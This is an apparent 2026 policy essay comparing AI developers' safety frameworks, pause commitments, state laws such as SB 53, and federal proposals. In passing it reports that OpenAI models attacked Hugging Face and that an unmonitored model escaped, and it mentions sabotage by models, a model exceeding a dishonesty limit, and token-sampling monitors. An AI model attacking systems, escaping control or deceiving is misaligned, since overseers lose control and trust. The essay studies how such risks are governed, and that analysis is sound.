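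Anthropic leads both assessments, but its B− looks much better than its 34%, mostly because the assessments used different standards. SaferAI compared the frameworks with risk management in mature industries, while the institute's experts applied their own absolute standards. Neither result means that Anthropic's models are safer than its rivals', and a company with weaker models may need fewer commitments. The institute didn't grade seven of the twelve developers with frameworks, including Microsoft and Amazon, and xAI and Anthropic have revised their frameworks since the institute's June cutoff.

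### When conduct and text diverge

Companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require. Anthropic's main policy requires it to report changes to its safety goals in each Risk Report, but its August 2026 report also has a section on changes to the policy. The section describes the two revised thresholds, the dates that a report covers, redactions, and governance and review, so readers who missed the original announcements can catch up there. Anthropic could drop the section from its next report without breaking a commitment.

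OpenAI introduced much more demanding measures after its models attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* connects the new safeguards to that incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's model Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required monitoring that samples every token, the small unit of text a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

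The 30-minute target is more specific than much of what the frameworks contain, and the 20% overhead suggests that OpenAI takes it seriously. But these measures came sixteen months after the current framework, so an assessment of that text would miss them. They also came after the attack, and OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

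In September OpenAI formally placed Astra, an important product, at the Critical level of its framework and acknowledged that it needed stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model at that level, and OpenAI had set the threshold more than a year earlier. Even a loosely worded framework can therefore affect a company's decisions, although the designation alone doesn't show that the safeguards were sufficient.

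Companies can also do less than they promise. A framework gets credit for a commitment as soon as the developer publishes it, and may keep that credit after the developer breaks it. xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, and Anthropic has acknowledged missing several requirements of its first policy.

Assessing developers' conduct would require evidence beyond the text, such as test logs, records of who approved a release and interviews with staff. Outsiders rarely have any of these. They can judge published deadlines and reports, so their assessments favour commitments that are easy to observe over those that matter most for safety.

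Anthropic's November pause on releasing new advanced models, reported by Eadicicco, would be particularly hard to score. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic had made clear that it could pause even when no commitment required it. If it paused on that basis in November, the policy sets no condition for when it may resume releases.

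## Can tighter commitments make safety worse?

Anthropic slowed down in November 2026 although no commitment required it to. Nine months earlier, it had deleted a commitment from its policy that might have required the slowdown. The people who rewrote the policy believe the old version's strict rules had begun to harm the company's safety work. They had worked under such rules for longer than anyone else in the industry, so their account is the best evidence available, though they also work for the company the rules restricted.

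### The case against the old policy

When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, it hoped that staff would treat safeguards as conditions for launch and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It also planned to use any crossed threshold as evidence to press governments and rivals to act, because it doubted that one company could put the safeguards for the highest levels in place alone.

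Anthropic reported in its announcement of version 3.0 that the first two hopes had largely come true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic built better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, doubts that the company would have made its models so hard to jailbreak on these subjects without a very similar policy. Many departments had to cooperate, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave busy people a reason to do so.

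The thresholds did much less to persuade outsiders. A company has little chance of convincing a government that its model is dangerous if the company itself isn't sure, and Anthropic wasn't. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial ends.

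Karnofsky's most serious complaint is about the old policy's incentives. Finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready in time. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky has an interest in defending his own rewrite, but admitting that the company's risk assessments were under this pressure is unflattering to his employer.

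He also thinks the rules directed effort to the wrong places. To meet its security standard, Anthropic worked hard on limiting how fast data could leave its servers, which makes it harder to steal a model's very large file of weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected duller, more general security work. Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought even skilled employees with authorized access shouldn't be able to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met that version even without the limits on data. The footnote that Anthropic changed in May 2025 settled the question in favour of the easier reading.

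The next level looked worse because most people took it to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that calls the highest security standard of this kind "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to meet such a requirement soon without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope the threshold was far away. He thought companies make more progress towards difficult but achievable goals than towards unachievable ones.

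The final argument is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Karnofsky expects that a lone pause on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist and help competitors raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader in a race is in the best position to propose a draw.

### What Anthropic removed and added

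Williams and Freund give a careful account of the changes, which matters because Anthropic itself clearly identified only about a third of them. The main ones were:

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would pause | No general commitment to pause |
| How far ahead the policy specified safeguards | Two levels | One level |
| Protecting weights from states | Anthropic's own future requirement | A recommendation for the whole industry |
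| AI that automates research | Two thresholds, with a case for safety due at the lower one | One threshold, close to the old higher one |
| Rivals' safeguards | Anthropic might weaken its own if a rival's were worse | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match better ones at similar cost |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Roadmap of safety goals |

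Anthropic also added a category for sabotage by its own models and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It kept the safeguards it already had.

In the policy, Anthropic says it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry because there are limits to what any single developer can do. The company used to start from strict future safeguards that it could relax if rivals lagged behind. Now it starts from weaker ones and will add to them if rivals add to theirs or if it has a clear lead. So if nobody can tell what rivals are doing, the weaker safeguards stay in place, rather than the strict ones as before.

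Anthropic could use the old escape clause only if a less careful rival had reached a threshold or was about to, so the clause was also narrower than defenders of the rewrite sometimes suggest. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic is now prepared to reach a dangerous threshold first.

### A promise that people relied on

Many critics on LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated AI risk for years, accepted that the old policy was unworkable but objected that Anthropic had presented it as a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

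Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. His words are consistent with that explanation, but a reader in 2023 would have come away with a stronger impression.

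Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, alleged that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite, agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the effect on regulation because he thought successful voluntary rules would have made laws easier to pass. He also conceded that Anthropic and its staff had shown poor judgement in presenting the commitments as much firmer than they turned out to be.

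Karnofsky responded to the complaint about broken promises by saying he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important plans based on those promises. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at will, saying he had pushed for this revision for about a year. The delay shows that changing the policy took effort, but outsiders had no part in the process and couldn't have stopped it.

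Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before a model forced the issue. He still wants the company to face consequences for it, because public anger was the only penalty for breaking the old commitments. Karnofsky had complained that people treated every loosening as dishonourable, but Mowshowitz thinks the commitments had value only because people reacted that way. He now wants Anthropic to say it is "intending" to do things, not that it is committed to them. The wording matters because a candidate who relies on a pledge when turning down another job can't reverse that decision if the company later rewrites the pledge.

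Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that without the pause commitment, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would pause, so they thought less had been lost than other critics did. They thought Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they preferred the third option.

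They remain concerned that rivals will weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports. They would also have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals. They argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Their endorsement depends on how well the company carries out the new policy and how rivals respond.

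### Would a lone pause help?

The argument about rivals is strongest against a pause with no end date. If a developer has a six-month lead and its safeguards will take two years to develop, it will lose the lead long before it can resume. A two-month pause would leave it four months ahead.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training, move its researchers to alignment and product work, and resume training if the pause doesn't cause others to pause. The company could define the pause around its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every rival. Irving also warns that a promise to pause only if others do is harder to carry out than it looks, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors.

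In *Against SURA* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander argues against the demand that careful companies "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever their rivals do. He supports a global pause, but if nobody can get one, he wants the careful companies to stop together just before superintelligence and use their joint lead for alignment research, which very advanced models could then help with. On this view, a two-month pause now would use up two months of lead that would be more useful just before superintelligence.

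So the disagreement between Irving and Alexander is partly about how likely rivals are to follow a company that pauses. A pause may justify giving up a third of a six-month lead if it has a good chance of starting a wider one. If there is almost no chance of that, the company is better off waiting, provided it does stop later.

The programmer Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Scott Alexander's plan amounts to ordinary racing, in which each side believes it is the good one and must get there first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone. A written commitment could answer part of Buterin's objection by specifying now when the company will use up its lead, but Anthropic found it couldn't keep that kind of promise.

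In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for staying in front. He says the company can show that responsible practices are possible and use competition for staff and customers to spread them, and that this works better from the lead. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of commitment, but it depends on the company's own belief. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that a company can also spread good practices from second place, and that Anthropic's practices are still inadequate.

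Anthropic's recent decisions provide a little evidence. The company delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure its weights and improve alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The model is now due in January, and more than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A company can therefore slow down alone without a rule forcing it to, which supports Karnofsky's confidence in flexibility. The delay also weakens the claim that slowing down alone is close to suicidal for a company, though it is too early to see how it will affect Anthropic.

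In April, Mowshowitz promised that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, he would say publicly that he had been wrong. Whether six weeks meets that condition depends on how the delay is measured. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's other research continued, and the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. A promise to "pause" therefore needs to specify whether research stops too.

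### Strict consequences and loose tests

Karnofsky attributes the pressure on risk assessment to the severity of the old commitments. The company also judged its own AI systems, which may explain as much of the pressure. A simple model shows how the two factors combine.

Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that a model is dangerous. Let C be what the company loses by declaring that the model has crossed a threshold, and H what it expects to lose if it says nothing about a model that really is dangerous. If a declaration avoids that second loss, a self-interested company will make one only when

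pH > C, or p > C/H.

Suppose H is 100. If a declaration means extra security work costing 5, the company will speak up once it is more than 5% sure. If it means a long pause costing 60, the company will wait until it is more than 60% sure. The stricter rule would then produce fewer warnings, as Karnofsky feared.

Anthropic lowered C by making the consequence milder. A framework can also give the decision to someone who wouldn't bear the consequence, or fix the test in advance so that there is less to decide. By March 2025, Anthropic had instead dropped its promises to specify tests in advance. Because Karnofsky joined full-time in January 2025, much of the pressure he describes arose under a policy with strict consequences and loose tests. His experience is good evidence against that combination, but it doesn't show what would have happened with tests registered in advance and an outside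 judge.

Anthropic activated stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was high. If the registered rule had treated the risk threshold as crossed unless ruled out, and had required a halt, Anthropic might have stopped for most of a year over a danger that didn't exist.

Outside auditors might not have helped much either. Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which auditors can halt development if they find a company's argument for safety unconvincing. He says nobody yet knows how to make a convincing argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on much as before with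 the auditors' approval.

One test of Karnofsky's theory came in November, after the rewrite, when Anthropic found that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, a finding like that would probably have implied a pause. The new policy made it easier to admit, as he predicted. But Anthropic was also selling shares at the time, and a company that misleads investors can face legal penalties, so the new policy may not be the main reason Anthropic disclosed the finding.

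### Can disclosure replace a trigger?

Anthropic expects its new reports to put some of the same pressure on the company that the pause commitment did. Karnofsky bases this on experience with a safeguards report the company published in 2025. When someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks most of the old policy's force came from this kind of embarrassment, and little from the threat of a halt. He admits it is an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful.

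The success with jailbreaks doesn't show whether a public goal is enough on its own, because Anthropic also faced the threat of a halt at the time. The company has since met a Roadmap goal on finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of schedule, with no such threat. That is encouraging, but Anthropic had chosen the goal to be achievable, and a goal would be harder to keep if the safeguard meant giving up a launch.

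Williams and Freund think a pause would draw far more attention than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, likes the emphasis on transparent reports but worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold creates such a moment, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

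Disclosure still has an advantage over a trigger when nobody anticipated the danger, because Anthropic can describe a new risk in its next report without having written a rule for it. But unless readers know what would count as too much risk, each report can make a slightly higher level seem normal. A developer could combine the two by keeping a numerical threshold that, when crossed, requires only a prompt public report and a board meeting. This would still provide a warning without giving the developer a strong reason to avoid triggering it.

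### A promise of fourteen days

In his November essay, Amodei also says that for the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The company is adopting this rule as an experiment to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. Amodei suggests that legislation start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

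The pledge is much more precise than a promise to pause if risks are unacceptable. An evaluator with access to the company's logs could check who used the model and when. The wording still has gaps. Anthropic doesn't define which models advance the frontier, and developers often keep training a model in stages, so people could dispute when the 14 days begin. Some research improves both safety and capabilities. And because the rule is an experiment, Anthropic could end it after one model.

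Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to the size of the promise. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI needs six more generations before its developers lose control of it, and that no progress at all happens during the waits. Anthropic would then buy the world

6 × 14 = 84 days,

or less than three months. He considers six generations a generous guess. Better definitions of "frontier" and "training" wouldn't answer him, since a perfectly checkable 14 days is still 14 days.

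Lifland is less dismissive and calls the pledge "non-negligible". He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The second delay is only a third of Häggström's 84 days, partly because staff can keep doing research with the previous model during a wait.

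With a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland's two estimates rise to about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. The legal version would therefore cause roughly four to five times as much delay. His estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. He would prefer an even longer wait.

The difference between a 14-day and a 90-day wait matters more when new models arrive quickly. Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, it can't use its latest model for research about 16% of the time. With a 90-day wait, it never can, because the next model is ready just as the wait ends. Its researchers would always work one generation behind, while a rival with no such rule could use its best model immediately. This is why Anthropic would accept the longer wait as a law for everyone but won't adopt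 it alone.

Häggström rejects that reasoning on moral grounds. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, so he has much less reason to accept a large disadvantage.

Precise promises tend to be small because a company that expects others to hold it to a number will choose one it is sure it can meet. Anthropic's old pause commitment was far more ambitious, with no limit on how long a pause might last, and the company abandoned it when keeping it began to look like a real sacrifice. A small promise that a company keeps can still be useful, because it gives staff practice and exposes problems in the definitions before anyone writes them into law. But legislators may treat 14 days as the normal figure because a leading company already uses it.

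Anthropic could have been precise and more ambitious by promising 14 days on its own and 60 days once OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt the same rule. It would lose little if they refused, and they would know exactly what it would do if they agreed. Irving's warning about ambiguous evidence applies here, since a company can't easily see which models its rivals use for research. Evaluators inside the companies could reduce that problem. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would need access to the relevant logs and permission to tell each company whether the other was complying.

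## Can better wording bind a developer without outside rules?

Anthropic wrote its commitment to a 14-day waiting period, decides what it means, and can amend or end it at any time. Sharper definitions would make it easier to see whether the company had kept the commitment, but would not take away these powers. Developers have the same powers over nearly every clause in their frameworks.

Developers can give some of their decision-making power to others. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release under terms that two state attorneys general secured, and a developer could sign a contract that gives an outside reviewer a veto for three years. These arrangements hold because an official or a court would enforce them, so a developer bound this way is relying on outside rules.

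Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants outside rules to come from government. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (July 2026) lists six minimum conditions for a federal law. Developers may advise on safety standards but not set them alone, and the government must make the standards mandatory and penalize breaches. Models must pass substantive tests, with results available to the public. The law must set out a fair procedure for blocking a dangerous model, and an independent party must verify compliance. Finally, federal law should displace state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other five conditions.

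As evidence, ARI says that each of the three leading companies has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. It also says that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Existing laws mostly require a developer to publish promises and keep them, which gives its lawyers a reason to be careful about what it promises.

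### A fine that can reward vague promises

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025), lists the grounds for fining a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity: failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or not complying with its own framework.

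Two invented developers, Arden and Bexley, each release four models a year and give outside testers 15 working days with each one. Arden's framework reads, "We will give outside testers at least 20 working days with every model before we release it." Bexley's reads, "We will give outside testers adequate time before release."

Arden and Bexley give the public the same protection. But Arden has broken its framework four times and could owe up to $4 million, while the state could fine Bexley only if it persuaded a court that 15 days was not "adequate".

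Let q be the chance that the state discovers and proves a breach, and F the fine. The expected fine for each release is

q × F.

Suppose q is 0.9 for Arden and 0.1 for Bexley, and that extending the tests to 20 days would cost either company $2 million in delayed sales. Arden then has three options, with these expected costs per release:

| Option | If the fine is $1 million | If the fine is $10 million |
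|---|---|---|
| Keep the precise clause and obey it | $2 million | $2 million |
| Keep the precise clause and break it | $0.9 million | $9 million |
| Switch to Bexley's clause and test for 15 days | $0.1 million | $1 million |

The loose clause is cheapest in both columns. A higher fine would stop Arden from breaking its clause but not from rewriting it.

Legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also limited the framework duty to large developers and gave those making less than $500 million a lighter reporting duty, according to the California Assembly. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Damage to its reputation would probably cost it more, but like the fine, that damage falls mainly on companies whose breaches can be proved.

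The example leaves out one advantage of precision. If Arden gives testers 20 days, it can show that it complied, while Bexley cannot be sure what a court will consider adequate. A developer that is confident of keeping its promise therefore has some reason to write it clearly. But few developers can be that confident, because launch dates slip and tests overrun.

There isn't enough evidence to say how much SB 53 has changed anyone's drafting. Anthropic's separate, thinner compliance framework is consistent with this incentive, but a company might also want a short document for regulators for convenience. To fine OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the state would first have to establish which reading of the clause was right. The attorney general's office has not said whether it is investigating.

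A legislature could reduce the reward for vagueness by borrowing a rule from contract law, under which courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. If that rule raised the chance of proving Bexley's breach above 20%, and the fine was $10 million, the expected fine under the loose clause would exceed $2 million per release, and Arden would do better to keep its precise clause and obey it. With a fine of $1 million, no rule of interpretation would be enough, because even a certain fine would cost less than the extra testing.

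### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law. OpenAI wants Congress to build on all three and considers their core elements similar enough to call an emerging consensus. ARI says that no law, including those in California, New York and Illinois, requires adequate safety practices. If ARI is right, Bexley's clause would be as attractive in New York and Illinois as it is in California.

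Illinois is also part of a move towards outside audits, which Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes as rapidly becoming the standard at state level. An audit would make it more likely that someone discovers Arden's breach. But an auditor checking Bexley against its own framework would have to decide what "adequate time" means or give the company the benefit of the doubt. So unless the law also controls what the framework contains, audits can widen the gap between the two companies.

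### Prescribing the contents

The EU's code of practice goes further than SB 53 because it specifies what a developer's framework must cover. Under the text by Samwald and colleagues, a developer that signs the code must include:

- the points at which it will run extra, lighter tests, and why it chose them
- its criteria for accepting a risk, including a series of risk tiers
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
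- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, can influence a decision to go ahead
- who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks
- how it will update the framework

The most unusual item is the forecast of when the developer will reach the next tier. The developer may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it has to justify the estimate and state its assumptions. Anyone with access to the framework can later compare the forecast with what happened. A developer that expects to reach the next tier within six months will also find it harder to explain why it hasn't started on the safeguards.

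Bexley couldn't satisfy this list with one sentence about adequate time. It could still write something vague under each heading, because the code asks only for a "high-level description" of safeguards and lets the developer define its own tiers. But the framework must also be at least "state-of-the-art", which limits that freedom because one company's good practice can raise the standard for the rest. A regulator is unlikely to adopt the most demanding reading, under which every signatory would need to match the best published practice on every point, like the hypothetical developer in SaferAI's assessment.

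The code also says that its commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the same rule had applied to companies' own frameworks, OpenAI would have struggled to defend the less protective reading of its clause.

Signing the code is voluntary, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it send their unredacted frameworks to the AI Office, so a regulator can compare them even where the public can't.

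### Who decides whether a framework is good enough?

ARI published the detailed proposal it had promised on 6 August. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for the frameworks of a handful of companies. The standards would apply to companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. In its framework, each company would have to define thresholds by a model's behaviour or test results, explain why the tests are good enough and specify when it would stop.

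Examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). The compliance examination would catch Arden, which gives testers 15 days after promising 20. If the federal minimum were 20 days, the adequacy examination would catch Bexley. Private firms might eventually do some of the compliance work, but ARI would never let the government delegate the judgment of adequacy.

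Developers could still amend their frameworks, as long as they didn't go below the minimum. The regulator would update its standards periodically and could relax a technical requirement only if the public's margin of safety didn't shrink. If a developer and the regulator disagreed over whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model at once, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

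This is the most complete answer to the problem of developers judging themselves, but it depends heavily on measurements that nobody can yet make well. The regulator must estimate the margin of safety to know that a relaxed standard leaves it intact. ARI also concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for ability and that no healthy market in private verification exists, so the government would have to hire the examiners itself.

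The blueprint's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI presumably offers this to reassure sceptics, but a deadlocked Congress could then let the federal minimum lapse without a vote.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July, would also have outsiders judge adequacy. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation says it would license independent organizations to assess whether a very large developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. He likes that the bill doesn't write detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, ARI welcomed some improvements over an earlier draft but objected that the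 bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### A "morally binding" accord

President Trump has preferred to let companies police themselves. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All six companies already had frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon also have frameworks but did not sign.

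*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. This could be progress for some of them, since most developers scored zero on internal audit in SaferAI's assessment.

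The wording has most of the weaknesses of the loose clauses in companies' frameworks. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. The outside auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company decided to monitor 1% of its model's conversations, the auditor could confirm that it did so without assessing whether 1% was enough. The quoted clauses set no deadlines for establishing the four layers and don't require the auditor to publish anything.

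Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Its text allows that the measures might one day belong in laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### When developers draft the law

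Two months later, Amodei proposed what should come next. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
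- Embedded evaluators would get roughly the access that employees have.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would take the final decision away from the developer, which no company's framework does. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that defected could endanger the public even if every other company behaved safely.

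Many critics object that a developer still writes its own commitments. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive has again asked the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company, and that the reception outside Anthropic was chilly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made the fuller argument in September, in response to Amodei's previous essay. Karpf thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but favours regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests and audits it already uses. He also expects highly paid jobs at AI companies to tempt away any evaluator good enough to check them. He compares such evaluators, if they have no government behind them, to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

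The charge of self-interest is a good reason to read a proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad. A power to block Anthropic's own training runs is hard to explain as a commercial advantage. The critics have better evidence in a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft.

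Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only translated the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the company's ideas about pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it wants, and that its draft may become the template. So the gap Zhu measured between a framework's announcement and its text can also appear between a company's principles and its bill.

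OpenAI had offered its own plan in June. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) goes through it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the plan, a company would write its framework, report on its own conduct and choose what to redact. An outside auditor would check compliance each year, but not whether the report was complete or the redactions justified. The government would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block the release, and the company could go ahead if the government missed a deadline. Letting a developer proceed when the government is late constrains it much less than requiring it to treat its own missed deadline as a failed test.

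Advocacy groups raised the broader objection with the Senate on 16 September. In a joint letter, ARI (2026) and others asked that any law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. Two of the signatories, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, have also pressed developers over the wording of their frameworks, so they evidently want better wording as well as a law.

### What drafting still contributes

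One argument for better drafting is that legislators have borrowed from voluntary texts. Developers began publishing frameworks in 2023, and in 2025 California required large developers to publish them. Khan, despite her criticism, calls the transparency rules the most build-ready part of OpenAI's plan because companies' published frameworks and reports already give Congress a template. The regulator ARI proposes would also draw on developers' published commitments when setting standards. If one company proved that a stricter measure was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers.

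Rules that borrow from companies' commitments can also copy their weaknesses. California adopted the form of the companies' frameworks but let the companies decide how strong their promises would be. Amodei says the White House Accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but the accord's call for an "auditor or evaluator" doesn't specify what access they would get. If a regulator bases its minimum requirements on what companies have already promised, companies that dislike regulation have a reason to promise less.

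Outside rules need careful drafting too. ARI reports that in June the Trump administration effectively restricted some of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back another, and that by August it was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. This is outside control, but developers can't plan for it and the public can't tell whether it protects anyone. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan never defines "severe risk", although its rules on tests, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. She also notes that officials still haven't settled which incidents companies must report under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks. A regulator could avoid some of that delay by using definitions that developers and evaluators have already tested against real models.

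Federal rules may also be a long way off. Democrats take control of Congress in January and say AI will be a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. For now, developers' frameworks remain one of the main things that state officials, auditors and employees can hold a company to.

Employees may benefit most from clear wording. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and Morrison Foerster notes that developers must give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents yearly notice of their rights. If a manager at Arden tells an employee to wrap up the outside tests after 15 days, the employee can point to the 20-day commitment and refuse. At Bexley, the same employee could only argue that 15 days was too few, probably with someone more senior and during launch week.
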